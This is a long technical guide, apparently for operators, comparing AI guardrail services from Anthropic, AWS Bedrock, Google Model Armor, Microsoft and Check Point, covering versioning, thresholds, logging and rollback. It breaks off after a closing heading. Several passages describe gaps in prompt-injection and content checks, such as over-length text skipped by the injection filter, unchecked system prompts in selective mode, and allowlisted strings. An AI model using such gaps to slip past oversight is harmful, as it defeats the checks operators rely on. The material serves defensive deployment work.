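The cybersecurity rules changed again with Fable 5.1, whose release Axios covered on September 1 in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier rules blocked. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at applying an unchanged rule.

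### What developers can see, pin and appeal

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default, but developers who use its API have to turn it on. Without fallback, a refused request returns a successful response with a stop reason of "refusal". If the refusal comes before any output, the content is empty, so an application that checks only for errors might show the customer a blank message. AWS, which also sells access to Fable 5, tells customers to treat refusals as a primary response path because refusals are much more common than with earlier Claude models.

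Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of November 2026, lists the categories that can accompany a refusal, including "cyber" and "bio". The response also contains a short explanation, but the sample response has no score or classifier version. Anthropic charges for refusals that occur before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, so billing is a rough clue to accuracy. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

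One mistaken flag can affect several later messages. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. Those requests don't produce a new refusal, so an operator who counts only refusals will underestimate how many answers came from the weaker model. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, which operators should log.

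Developers can choose up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's recommendation, which can change. Choosing a model by name doesn't lock the version of the classifier in front of it. The July and August updates both changed which requests "claude-fable-5" would answer under the same name. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is similar in that customers can pin their settings, but the underlying detector still changes. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the August update reached Anthropic's own services first and other cloud platforms later. For a time, the same request to the same model could get different results depending on where the customer bought access.

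The classifiers also check files, search results and other material that the model reads. If the shop used Fable 5, a product review could trigger a block even though the customer had asked an ordinary question. The shop could not explain the block by looking only at the customer's message.

Users can edit a blocked message and try again, or report the block through a feedback button. Anthropic uses these reports to improve the classifiers but does not promise to review each decision. Security and life-science professionals can apply for verification programs that give them models with looser safeguards. A shop using OpenAI's endpoint decides for itself what to do with a score, so it can overrule a mistaken flag immediately.

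## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: a working draft and numbered versions

Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for running models from many companies. Its Guardrails feature lets customers write much of the rule set and save it under a version number. But AWS supplies the detectors and keeps upgrading them, so saving a version does not freeze everything that affects a decision.

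### Six kinds of policy

A customer can combine six kinds of policy in one guardrail, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

| Policy | What the customer sets | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | A strength for each of six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | Rates its confidence that the text belongs in the category |
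| Denied topics | A name, a definition and optional sample phrases | Looks for text that fits the description |
| Word filters | Words and phrases, plus AWS's own profanity list | Exact match |
| Sensitive information | Types of personal data, custom patterns, and whether to block or mask | Estimates whether text is, say, an address; matches custom patterns exactly |
| Contextual grounding | Thresholds | Compares the answer with a source text and the user's question |
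| Automated reasoning | Logical rules | Tests the answer's claims against the rules |

Content filters rate their confidence that text is harmful as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The customer sets a "filter strength" on the same scale, and raising it blocks text at lower confidence levels. A filter at HIGH strength blocks even text that it rates LOW, as AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. If the shop's violence filter blocked a message from a customer who had scalded a hand, the shop would lower the strength. Unlike with OpenAI's scores, it couldn't choose a cutoff between two levels.

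How well a denied topic works depends on how well the customer describes it. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses the example of investment advice, with a one-sentence definition and sample phrases such as "Should I invest in gold?" AWS allows up to five sample phrases and recommends a precise definition.

Grounding checks look for answers that contradict the source or add to it. If the shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return a kettle, an answer that promises 60 days should fail. A strict check might also reject a correctly calculated return deadline, because the date itself isn't in the policy.

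An application can use the guardrail without a Bedrock model by sending any text to an operation called ApplyGuardrail, which returns a decision. The application has to make each call and act on the result. *Use Guardrails for safeguarding generative AI applications*, a post on AWS's community site, demonstrates this with a model on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform. The guardrail masked a health insurance number in the model's answer and left the rest unchanged.

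### Automated reasoning checks

The automated reasoning policy is unusual because part of it is mathematical proof. The customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and Bedrock turns it into variables and logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses this rule about parental leave:

isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

A full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the model answers that the employee is eligible. The check has two steps:

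1. Several language models independently translate the exchange into logic: isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18, and the answer claims that eligibleForParentalLeave is true.
2. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements are consistent, compares these values with the rules. Here the claim follows from the rule, so the result is VALID.

A claim that contradicts the rules is INVALID. If the rules neither prove nor contradict the claim, the result is SATISFIABLE, which can happen even when a policy looks complete to a human reader. Suppose the employee had worked for only six months and the model's answer was still yes. The rule above covers who is eligible but not who is ineligible, so it doesn't contradict the answer. AWS's deployment example adds a second rule that part-time staff and those with 12 months or less are not eligible, which would make the answer INVALID.

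The second step is sound, but the first can go wrong. Bedrock measures confidence in a translation by the share of models that agree on it. If two out of three agreed, the translation would pass a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 Bedrock would report it as ambiguous. The check also ignores facts that have no variable. In an AWS example, a student says a fake doctor's note entitles them to hand in homework late. The result may be VALID if no variable records whether the note is real.

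AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A customer would also need to know how many wrong answers the check accepts and how well it handles their own rules and their users' wording.

Automated Reasoning checks return a result but never block anything. The application decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists other limits: the checks support only US English, need the complete answer rather than a stream, and don't protect against prompt injection.

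In June 2026 AWS added a way to repair these policies automatically. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the customer writes tests in ordinary language and the system works out what changes would make the policy pass them. This saves work, but the tests need as much care as the rules, because the system could change a correct rule to match a wrong expected answer.

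### Saving and naming versions

Every guardrail has a working draft, which the customer edits. When the customer is satisfied, they create a version, which is a numbered snapshot of the draft. Later edits change only the draft. An application specifies both the guardrail and the version, so creating version 4 doesn't affect an application that uses version 3. If an application specifies "DRAFT" instead of a number, it gets every later edit, including unfinished ones.

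Leaving out the version has different effects in different requests. A request to read a guardrail's settings returns the draft, according to AWS's *View information about guardrail versions*. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* requires a version, either a number or DRAFT. A delete request without a version removes the guardrail and all its versions, according to AWS's *DeleteGuardrail*. If a bug in a clean-up script drops the version number, the script could therefore delete the version customers are using and every version the operator could have gone back to.

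Customers can compare versions by trying the same prompts on each in a test window, or by reading the settings of two versions through the API and looking for differences. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* notes that an access policy for a guardrail applies to all its versions, so an operator can't use such a policy to let a team read version 3 but not the draft.

According to AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion*, the request that creates a version identifies the guardrail but not the state of the draft that the customer tested. If a colleague edits the draft between the test and the snapshot, the new version will include the untested edit.

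Automated reasoning policies have a safeguard against this. They have their own drafts and numbered versions, and AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application* says that saving a version requires a hash, a short code calculated from the policy's contents, to confirm that the customer is saving the policy they tested. A guardrail refers to one numbered version of the policy. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a guardrail can refer to the policy's draft instead. The concepts page allows it, but the deployment page says that a reference without a version number causes an error.

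These two layers add steps to an update. If the handbook changes, the customer saves a new version of the policy, points the guardrail's draft to it, saves a new version of the guardrail, and moves the application to that version.

### One change, from version 3 to version 4 and back

Version 3 of the shop's guardrail has a denied topic called "Medical", defined as "Questions or advice about illnesses, injuries, medicines or treatment." The definition worked well until the shop began selling travel insurance. The numbers below are invented.

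1. **The problem.** A customer asks whether the insurance covers people with asthma, and the guardrail blocks the question. The operator finds many similar blocks in the logs.
2. **The edit.** In the draft, the operator changes the definition to "Diagnosing an illness or injury, or recommending a medicine, dose or treatment." Customers still get version 3.
3. **The test.** The operator runs 200 insurance questions and 200 requests for medical advice through version 3 and the draft. Version 3 blocks 124 of the insurance questions and the draft blocks 8. Of the requests for medical advice, version 3 blocks 186 and the draft 182.
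4. **The snapshot.** The operator creates a version, and Bedrock returns the number 4. The operator reads its settings back to make sure nobody else's edit is in them.
5. **The move.** The shop changes the version number in the application's configuration from 3 to 4. Customers can now ask about asthma.
6. **The regression.** A customer with a chest infection asks whether it's safe to fly on Friday, and the agent says yes. The question asks for neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, so version 4 allows it. Version 3 would have blocked it, but the test set had no questions about fitness to fly.
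7. **The return.** The shop changes the number back to 3, without having to rebuild the old settings. The guardrail blocks dangerous questions about flying again, but also the ones about asthma.

The rollback changes which version the application calls, but the draft still contains the faulty definition. If another employee then fixed an unrelated word filter and created version 5, that version would contain the fault too. The operator should either correct the definition at once or copy version 3's settings back into the draft, and add questions about flying to the test set.

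This also works only if version 3 still exists. Before the shop deletes a version, the console warns about resources that depend on it, according to AWS's *Delete a version of a guardrail* (2026). That warning probably wouldn't cover a version number written in the shop's own code, and certainly not a plan to return to version 3 if version 4 failed.

### What a version number does not freeze

A numbered version fixes the customer's settings, such as definitions, filter strengths and actions. AWS runs the detectors that apply those settings. The clearest evidence that the detectors change is an entry of November 19, 2025, in AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. It records an upgrade to how content filters, prompt-attack detection and denied topics handle code in the Standard tier, "without requiring changes to existing configurations".

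A software company that had called version 3 of a Standard-tier guardrail since October 2025 could therefore have got different decisions on the same code in December without editing anything. The upgrade probably helped most customers, but AWS doesn't say how many decisions changed.

As of November 2026, customers have some control over such changes because they can choose between two tiers. The Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier, which AWS introduced in June 2025, supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). The Standard tier also allows definitions of up to 1,000 characters for denied topics, compared with 200 in Classic.

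The tier is a guardrail setting, so a version fixes the choice between Classic and Standard, but not the model behind that tier, as the November upgrade showed. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says choosing a tier lets customers decide when to adopt new capabilities or "maintain consistency". Classic may well be the steadier choice, but AWS doesn't promise there that Classic's detectors will never change.

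AWS gives more explicit guidance on moving between tiers. The Standard tier now covers grounding checks too, and accepts answers that summarize or reason from the source instead of repeating it. AWS says one reason to stay on Classic is that a customer has tuned thresholds there and hasn't tested them on Standard. It also suggests moving less important applications first. Because customers change the tier in the draft, they can return to the old tier by calling the old version.

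Two other parts of a guardrail can change without a new version number. One is AWS's profanity list. The settings that Bedrock returns for a version identify this list only by its type, while they list the customer's own words in full. The other is the set of language models that translate text into logic for automated reasoning. The exported policy contains the rules, variables and types but not these models, so a new model could translate "two years" differently while the rules and the version number stayed the same.

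This is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where a customer can pin the model and keeps the threshold in their own code. It also limits what a rollback can do. If the shop returns to version 3 after months of using another version, it gets the old settings with the current detectors, which may not produce the old decisions. An operator can check for this by running the same saved messages through the active version every week. If decisions change while the version stays the same, AWS probably caused the change.

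### Detect mode, traces and logs

Bedrock calls its log-only mode "detect mode". When the customer sets a policy's action to NONE, the guardrail only reports matches in its trace, a record that can accompany the response. In AWS's example, the trace shows that a violence filter at HIGH strength found a LOW-confidence match and took no action. An operator can tell from this that the filter would have blocked the text with blocking on, but would have let it through at a lower strength.

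Setting the action to NONE is different from disabling a check. A disabled check costs nothing, but according to AWS's *GuardrailWord*, its evaluation doesn't appear in the response, so the operator can't see what the check would have caught.

The action is part of the settings, so if the shop saves version 4 in detect mode and likes the results, it has to change the action in the draft and create version 5 before the guardrail blocks anything. A cleaner method is to run version 4 in shadow mode by also sending each text to it through ApplyGuardrail. The shop pays for both checks but can later switch to exactly the version it tested.

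Since June 2026, applications can also run checks without creating a guardrail. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an operation that returns scores from 0 to 1 for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, and lets the application decide how to act on them. An agent can run a different check at each step, such as before a refund or after reading a delivery note. These checks have no guardrail ID or version, so the thresholds are in the application's code, where developers must version them.

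For ordinary guardrails, the response can include the guardrail and version applied, and the trace lists each content filter's category, confidence, strength and action. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* has no field for the detector's version, so the operator needs both the guardrail's version and the date of each decision to connect a change in behavior with an upgrade like the one in November 2025.

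Customers can also turn on invocation logs, which save requests to Bedrock models and the responses. Security teams search such records for attacks. For example, detection.fyi's alert rule *Unusual High Denied Topic Blocks Detected* detects sudden increases in denied-topic blocks. The shop's launch of travel insurance could have set off the same alert, so whoever receives it should read some of the blocked messages before treating the senders as attackers.

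CloudTrail, AWS's log of administrative actions, separately records changes to the guardrail. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* tells investigators to confirm that each edit or deletion has a matching change request and was made by someone authorized to make it. CloudTrail would show who edited the shop's draft between the test and the snapshot, but the shop would still need its own notes on why the definition changed.

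### Guardrails for a whole organization

Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to impose a guardrail on all Bedrock model calls in an account or across an organization's accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on each application to call one (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). Google and Microsoft also let organizations set minimum rules that applications inherit.

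AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* requires an organization's policy to name a numbered version of a guardrail rather than the draft, so an unfinished edit can't reach every application at once. The guardrail also has to exist in each region where the policy applies. Each region's guardrail has its own version numbers, so version 4 in Ireland and version 4 in Ohio could contain different rules.

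Up to three guardrails can apply to one request, one each from the organization, the account and the application. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, says that all of them run and the strictest setting wins. The shop's travel-insurance problem would have been harder to fix if its parent company had imposed the broad medical topic, because the company's guardrail would still have blocked the question about asthma after the shop narrowed its own definition and moved to version 4. According to AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails*, the response shows whether the application, the account or the organization applied a guardrail, so the shop could have found out whom to ask for a change.

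Applications can mark parts of a prompt for checking, and the central team decides whether to respect those marks. The imposed guardrail checks everything by default, but with the "selective" setting it checks only the marked parts. If an application marks nothing, a selective guardrail still checks all the user's messages but none of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Under this setting, a developer who puts retrieved product reviews in the system prompt without marking them would leave them unchecked.

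Mistakes in a central policy also affect more people. AWS warns that naming a nonexistent guardrail can leave the safeguards unenforced and stop the affected accounts from using Bedrock models. Automated reasoning policies don't work with central enforcement, and including one causes failures when applications run, according to the preview documentation. A central team can limit the damage by attaching a new version to a few accounts first, since different accounts can have different policies.

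## Google Model Armor and Azure AI Content Safety: shared settings for many applications

Google and Microsoft both let many applications share one set of filter settings, so a central team can correct a rule once instead of asking every developer to do it. Google's Model Armor checks prompts and responses for applications on Google Cloud or elsewhere. Microsoft's filters come from Azure AI Content Safety, and developers apply them as guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications and agents.

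### What a Model Armor template contains

A Model Armor template is a saved set of filters and thresholds. An application sends each prompt and response to Model Armor with the name of a template and gets back a result for every filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists the filters below.

| Filter | What it looks for | What the customer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content | A confidence level for each category |
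| Child sexual abuse material | References to such material | On or off, and a confidence level |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Attempts to override the model's instructions or safety rules | On or off, and a confidence level |
| Sensitive data | Six fixed types, such as card numbers, or types the customer defines | Basic mode, which only detects, or advanced mode, which can also mask |
| Malicious URLs | Links to phishing sites or malware | On or off |

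Customers have been able to turn off the filter for child sexual abuse material since November 5, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, but the overview still says they can't.

Google Cloud recommends separate templates for prompts and responses because the risks differ. The shop's input template would mainly check for prompt injection, and its output template would mainly check for leaked data, such as another customer's address.

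Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the reference for a template's fields, lists no equivalent of Bedrock's denied topics. The overview mentions a support bot with "custom rules" against discussing competitors, but doesn't explain where the customer writes them. So the shop would probably have to keep its rule about medical advice in the agent's own code.

Model Armor also evaluates each prompt and response without the earlier conversation. If a customer asks whether it's safe to fly with a chest infection and the agent answers "Yes, that's fine", the filter checks that answer without the customer's question.

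### From "high" to "low and above"

Most of these filters rate their confidence that a text is a violation as low, medium or high. At the "high" setting, Model Armor flags only texts with a high rating. "Medium and above" also flags those with a medium rating, and "low and above" flags texts with any of the three ratings.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are abusive. With invented but plausible ratings, the harassment filter might produce these results:

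| Setting | Abusive messages flagged | Ordinary messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Medium and above | 850 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Low and above | 950 | 20,000 | 4.5% |

Changing the setting from "high" to "low and above" catches 350 more abusive messages but also flags 19,800 more ordinary ones, about 57 for each extra abusive message caught. Many of the ordinary messages would come from angry customers with a real complaint. For this reason, Google Cloud advises against "low and above" for general content categories, though it says the setting may suit prompt injection where a missed attack would be very harmful.

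People who know Bedrock can easily set Model Armor's filters backwards, because "high" blocks the least in Model Armor but the most in Bedrock, where it refers to filter strength.

The default level for content filters is also unclear. Google Cloud says in one place that a filter without a stated level gets "a reasonable default" for its category, and in another that an unspecified level means "low and above". An operator who leaves the field empty could therefore get the strictest setting without choosing it, so it's safer to set a level for every filter.

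Google's advice on prompt injection also varies. The overview suggests starting at medium for most applications, while Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* recommends high. The shop can test both settings on its own messages. Since October 27, it has been able to try sample prompts on a template in the console.

Changing a threshold to fix a false block on one phrase also affects how the filter treats other text. In September 2026, Google introduced a preview of exclusion rules, which are lists of words or patterns that stop the injection and content filters from flagging harmless text. If the shop sold a fly spray called "Instant Death", it could exclude the product's name and leave the threshold alone. It would then need to test that real threats containing the same words still trigger the filter.

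### Inspecting and blocking

A Model Armor template either inspects only or inspects and blocks. "Inspect only", Google's log-only mode, sends its records to Cloud Logging, so it's useful only if the customer has turned logging on. Google Cloud recommends starting in this mode, reading the logs and adjusting the levels before blocking.

In blocking mode, Model Armor returns a verdict, and the calling service has to enforce it. Google's own integrations do this, but if the shop calls Model Armor from its own code and a developer forgets to act on the verdict, the customer still gets the answer.

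The choice applies to the whole template, whereas Bedrock customers can set an action for each policy. The shop therefore can't try out a stricter harassment level in a template that must keep blocking prompt injections. It can use shadow mode by also sending the same messages to a second template that only inspects them. Google charges by the token, so the shop would pay for both checks.

### Text that is too long to check

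Model Armor's limits have grown quickly. In May 2025 every filter handled 2,000 tokens, and on August 25, 2026, Google raised the limit for most filters to 65,536. These were the limits in early December 2026, according to Google Cloud:

| Filter | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters |
| Responsible AI | 65,536 tokens |
| Child sexual abuse material | 65,536 tokens |
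| Sensitive data | 0.5 MB, or about 130,000 tokens of English |
| Malicious URLs | The first 256 URLs |

If a user pastes in 300,000 characters of correspondence, or about 75,000 tokens, the text is within the limit for sensitive data but too long for the injection filter. The injection filter still reports a match if it finds an attack, but if it finds nothing, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND".

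An application that looks only for a match will treat the skipped text as clean, which is another way to fail open by accident. The application should treat a skipped check as a failed one, and perhaps hold any refund until a person has read the letter. Google Cloud's *Best practices for scaling and high traffic* suggests splitting long inputs into smaller pieces. The pieces should overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one piece appears whole in the next. Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 MB, but it has no token limit for text streamed in real-time mode.

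One template setting makes Model Armor ignore failures of individual detectors. Google's sample command for creating a template turns this setting on, so a developer who copies the command may enable it without realizing.

### Floor settings and which level wins

A floor setting is the minimum that templates have to meet. Model Armor won't save a new or edited template that is less strict than the floor. A project's floor can also screen traffic without a template if the traffic goes to Google's Gemini models or to Google Cloud's MCP servers, which give agents access to tools.

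Google Cloud customers arrange their work in projects, group projects into folders, and keep all of them under one organization. Floors can exist at each level. Suppose the shop's parent company sets these:

- Organization: every template must filter hate speech at "medium and above".
- Retail folder: every template must check for malicious URLs.
- Kettle shop's project: every template must detect prompt injection at "medium and above".

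| Project | Its own choice | What its templates must include |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, outside the retail folder | Inherit | Hate-speech filter |
| Furniture shop, in the retail folder | Inherit | URL filter, and possibly the hate-speech filter |
| Kettle shop, in the retail folder | Custom | Injection filter only |
| Toy shop, in the retail folder | Disable | Nothing |

According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, the lowest-level settings take precedence, so a project's custom floor overrides whatever it would have inherited. By adding its own rule, the kettle shop dropped the two it would have inherited, perhaps without noticing. To keep all three, it has to repeat those two in its own floor.

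The furniture shop's case is uncertain because Google gives no example in which an organization and a folder both have floors. According to the page, the setting lower in the hierarchy takes precedence in a conflict, but an organization's floor also applies to everything in the organization. The shop could find out by trying to save a template without the hate-speech filter.

Bedrock handles conflicts the opposite way. It runs every guardrail that applies to a request and uses the strictest result. Google's system gives local teams more freedom, but its floor is closer to a default than a minimum because a project can replace or disable it. Google added a stronger control in 2026. Custom organization policies can require particular filters in templates since October 21 and in floor settings since November 17. A parent company that wants a real minimum should also use these policies.

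Floor settings leave several other gaps:

- They don't check a template's settings for sensitive data, so a template that ignores card numbers can still pass.
- They don't change templates that already exist. An older, weaker template keeps working, although customers on the two higher tiers of Google's Security Command Center get a high-severity alert about it.
- If a call to Gemini names a template, the template's filters apply instead of the project's floor, according to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*. An old template that nobody has tightened could therefore weaken the check on that call.

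The floor settings may also not apply at all to an application that uses another company's model and never calls Model Armor. One remedy is to put Model Armor in the network path as an LLM firewall. Google has offered this for agents through its Agent Gateway since April 2026, at first as a preview.

### Pinning Google's detectors

Model Armor has numbered versions of its detectors, which Bedrock doesn't offer for its content filters. Since May 2026, users have been able to set a template to a numbered version, such as v3, or to one of two labels that move to newer versions over time. "Latest" gets new detectors first, while "Stable", the default, changes only when Google promotes a newer version. Every result includes the version that produced it, so the shop can tell from its logs whether a change in decisions coincided with a new detector.

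Pinning a template to a version works only until that version retires, 90 days after a new version becomes Stable. The template then uses the current Stable version. Google made v3 Stable in most regions on September 18, 2026, and v1 and v2 retire there on December 17. Templates in those regions that are still pinned to v1 or v2 will switch to v3 that day, even if their owners haven't tested it.

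Google can also change the promotion date. In early August it announced the promotion for August 31, and in early September it changed the date to "on or before September 25". The best time to test a new version is while it is still Latest, a period that lasted almost four months for v3.

The version that "stable" refers to also depends on the region. In Seoul it is still v1, so if the shop runs identical templates in Seoul and Tokyo, the two can make different decisions about the same message.

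Filtering can change even when a customer pins a version. The filters for sensitive data and malicious URLs have no versions. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records changes to v3 in July and to v4 in November, each while the version was Latest, although Google's reference describes a pinned version as "immutable". On October 9, after v3 had become Stable, the Google Cloud release notes announced better injection detection in emails and documents from Google Workspace, for templates on v3 or later in two large regions. A customer screening such emails with v3 pinned could have got different decisions from one day to the next.

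Google describes these updates with phrases such as "significantly reduced false positives" but gives no rates. It also doesn't say whether v4 will still rate a text as medium if v3 did. The shop has to measure this on its own messages.

### Templates without a history

The template has no numbered versions. The API can create, read, list, edit and delete templates, but Google Cloud lists no operation for reading or restoring an earlier state. An edit changes the template in place for every application that calls it. The template records when someone last changed it, but not what it contained before.

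According to Google Cloud, an edit that doesn't name the fields to change updates the entire filter configuration. A script meant to adjust only the harassment level could therefore erase the injection filter's settings, which would disable that filter. Without a saved copy, the shop would have to restore the settings from memory.

Teams usually keep Model Armor templates in infrastructure code, which consists of text files that a tool uses to create cloud resources. Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, has supported Model Armor templates and floor settings since July 2025. Teams can store the files in Git, review each change and restore an old template by applying an old file.

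Restoring a file still means editing a template in use. Creating a new template for each change, such as "shop-input-4", and leaving "shop-input-3" unchanged is closer to Bedrock's numbered snapshots. The application can then switch between them by changing one name.

Neither method covers everything if the shop uses the advanced mode for sensitive data, because the Model Armor template then contains only the name of another template, in Google's Sensitive Data Protection service. Someone could edit that second template and change what Model Armor masks without changing "shop-input-4". The shop should keep both templates in the same repository.

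### Microsoft's filters and Prompt Shields

Microsoft's content filters rate how severe the content is, while Google's rate how confident the detector is that the content is harmful. A message that clearly contains a mild insult could get a high harassment rating from Model Armor but should get a low rating on a severity scale. The shop therefore couldn't copy a "medium" threshold from one product to the other and expect similar decisions.

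The four levels on Microsoft's scale are safe, low, medium and high. The customer chooses the lowest level at which the filter acts, so a threshold of medium covers both medium and high. Open Exam Prep's *1.3 Content Safety and Governance*, a study guide, notes that text rated safe can still appear in the annotations, which are the findings the filter returns to the application.

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's detector for attacks on the model's instructions. It distinguishes user attacks, such as a jailbreak in a customer's message, from document attacks, which are prompt injections in material the model reads, such as a product review. Separate results help the operator choose a response. The operator might refuse the customer after a user attack, but remove the review and still answer the question after a document attack.

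Customers can also write blocklists of their own terms. The shop might list the name of a recalled kettle so that the agent never recommends it. But if the list also applied to shoppers' messages, it would block questions about how to return the kettle. The word lists in Model Armor's exclusion rules instead prevent a filter from flagging text.

For some checks, the customer can choose to only annotate text or to block it. In annotate-only mode, the application receives the finding with the answer, and its code determines what happens next. This works as a log-only mode if the application saves the annotations. Blocking stops the text without relying on the application's code.

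### Controls for agents in Foundry

Microsoft warns that guardrails applied only to the model can leave an agent's tools unprotected, including tools that write to databases or start other processes. Foundry therefore lets developers attach guardrails to the agent, with the four checkpoints described earlier. Microsoft says its injection classifier scans documents, tool responses and the emails that trigger an agent. In the shop, the classifier could catch the instruction planted in a delivery note before the agent acted on it.

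One guardrail can apply to many models and agents in a project, but controls that make sense only for agents don't run on models. Suppose the shop attaches the same guardrail to its returns agent and to a model that another team calls directly, using its own code to look up orders. The guardrail checks the agent's tool responses but not the results of the other team's order lookups, although the settings for both show the same guardrail.

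Although the product allows more sharing, Microsoft recommends tailoring guardrails to each agent instead of applying a single default. It offers a guided setup that asks about the agent and suggests controls.

Microsoft says developers can configure these guardrails in the Foundry portal or through an API. With the API, they can keep the settings in a repository, as with Model Armor and Terraform, and resend an old file after a bad change. If someone fixes an urgent problem in the portal, they also have to copy the fix into the file, or the next automated release may undo it. As with Bedrock, restoring old settings may not restore the old detector, so the shop should log the date of each decision and the commit of its settings file.

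### One correction, one mistake

Suppose the parent company has 20 shops that all call the same Model Armor template, and a new kind of complaint starts triggering the injection filter. One person can fix the problem for every shop by adding an exclusion rule to the template. If each shop had its own template, somebody would have to make the same edit 20 times, and a shop with no security staff might go months without it.

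Now suppose the same person mistakenly changes the harassment filter from "high" to "low and above". At the rates in the earlier example, each shop wrongly blocks 660 more messages a day, or 13,200 across 20 shops. Model Armor has no operation for restoring a template, so someone has to find out what the old setting was before changing it back.

If the company mistakenly sets the organization's floor to "low and above", existing templates keep their old level, so customers may notice nothing. But when a shop tries to edit its template for an unrelated reason, Model Armor won't save the edit until the template also adopts "low and above", and an employee in a hurry may accept the change. In a project whose floor screens Gemini traffic directly, though, a change to that floor takes effect within minutes.

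The company can limit the damage from a bad change while keeping most of the benefit of sharing. It could put each change in a new template, run it in "inspect only" mode beside the old one, and then move one shop to it for a few days before moving the other 19. The first shop should have enough traffic to reveal a problem. The mistake above would be obvious within hours at a shop where it caused 660 extra blocks a day, but a shop with a thousandth of that traffic would see fewer than one extra block a day.

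## Third-party firewalls and open toolkits: Lakera, Cloudflare, NeMo Guardrails and others

A company that uses models from several providers may want a guardrail that isn't tied to any of them. It can send each text to a hosted detection service, filter traffic at the network edge before it reaches the application, or run an open toolkit on its own servers. This choice determines who can change the rules and whether anyone can stop the detector from changing.

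### Lakera Guard, a hosted detection service

The security company Check Point (2025) announced in September that it had agreed to buy Lakera, and it now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails. An application sends the service a text and gets back a true-or-false field called "flagged". The application's own code must then block the text or let it through.

According to Check Point's *Policies*, customers set the rules in a policy, which lists the detectors to run and a sensitivity level from L1 to L4. At L1, a detector flags only its highest-confidence matches. At L4, which Check Point labels "paranoid", it also flags weak matches. Each application, or part of one, is a "project" with one policy, and many projects can share a policy.

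L4 is the default level. A request without a project ID gets a default policy that runs Check Point's detectors at L4, with enforcement always on. If the shop's developer forgot to include the ID, this default policy could block customers with ordinary complaints, and editing the shop's own policy wouldn't help.

To choose a level, the operator can use a simulator that shows how often each one would have flagged the project's traffic over the past 30 days. The simulator doesn't show how many of those flags are correct, but an operator who knows roughly how common violations are can use the flag rate to estimate an upper limit on precision. The flag rates below are invented, and 0.5% of the shop's messages violate policy, as before.

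| Level | Messages flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.6% | 83% |
| L2 | 1.4% | 36% |
| L3 | 4% | 13% |
| L4 | 12% | 4% |

At L4, 96% of flags would be wrong even if the detector caught every violation. The shop can rule out L4 without reading any messages, but it can't tell from these figures how many violations L1 would miss. The simulator also can't test detectors that were off during the period, because it doesn't rerun them on old traffic.

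In Check Point's log-only "Detect" mode, "flagged" is false whatever the detectors find. Check Point's *Projects* explains that operators can switch a project between Detect and Enforce modes without changing code, so they can quickly stop a wave of false blocks. But the mode applies to the whole project, so if the shop turned off blocking because of a faulty violence check, it would also stop blocking prompt injections.

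Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends starting in Detect mode and calibrating on about 6,000 representative data points. In the shop's traffic, 6,000 messages would include about 5,970 legitimate ones, enough to measure a 1% false-block rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Only about 30 would be violations, so the estimated detection rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points. The shop would need to collect more examples of attacks before relying on that estimate.

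Only administrators can edit an enterprise customer's policies, and Check Point's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails* warns that edits take effect within a couple of minutes. Check Point logs every edit, but customers must ask its support team for the full history. Operators can select a policy version to analyze in the simulator, but the editing instructions include no step for restoring one. As with Model Armor templates, it's safer to create a new policy for each change and keep the old one, so the shop can switch the project back to it.

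Customers can correct urgent mistakes by listing exact strings that the service should always allow or always flag. Check Point recommends this only as a temporary measure while it improves the detector, because an allowed string can create a loophole.

### How detector updates reach customers

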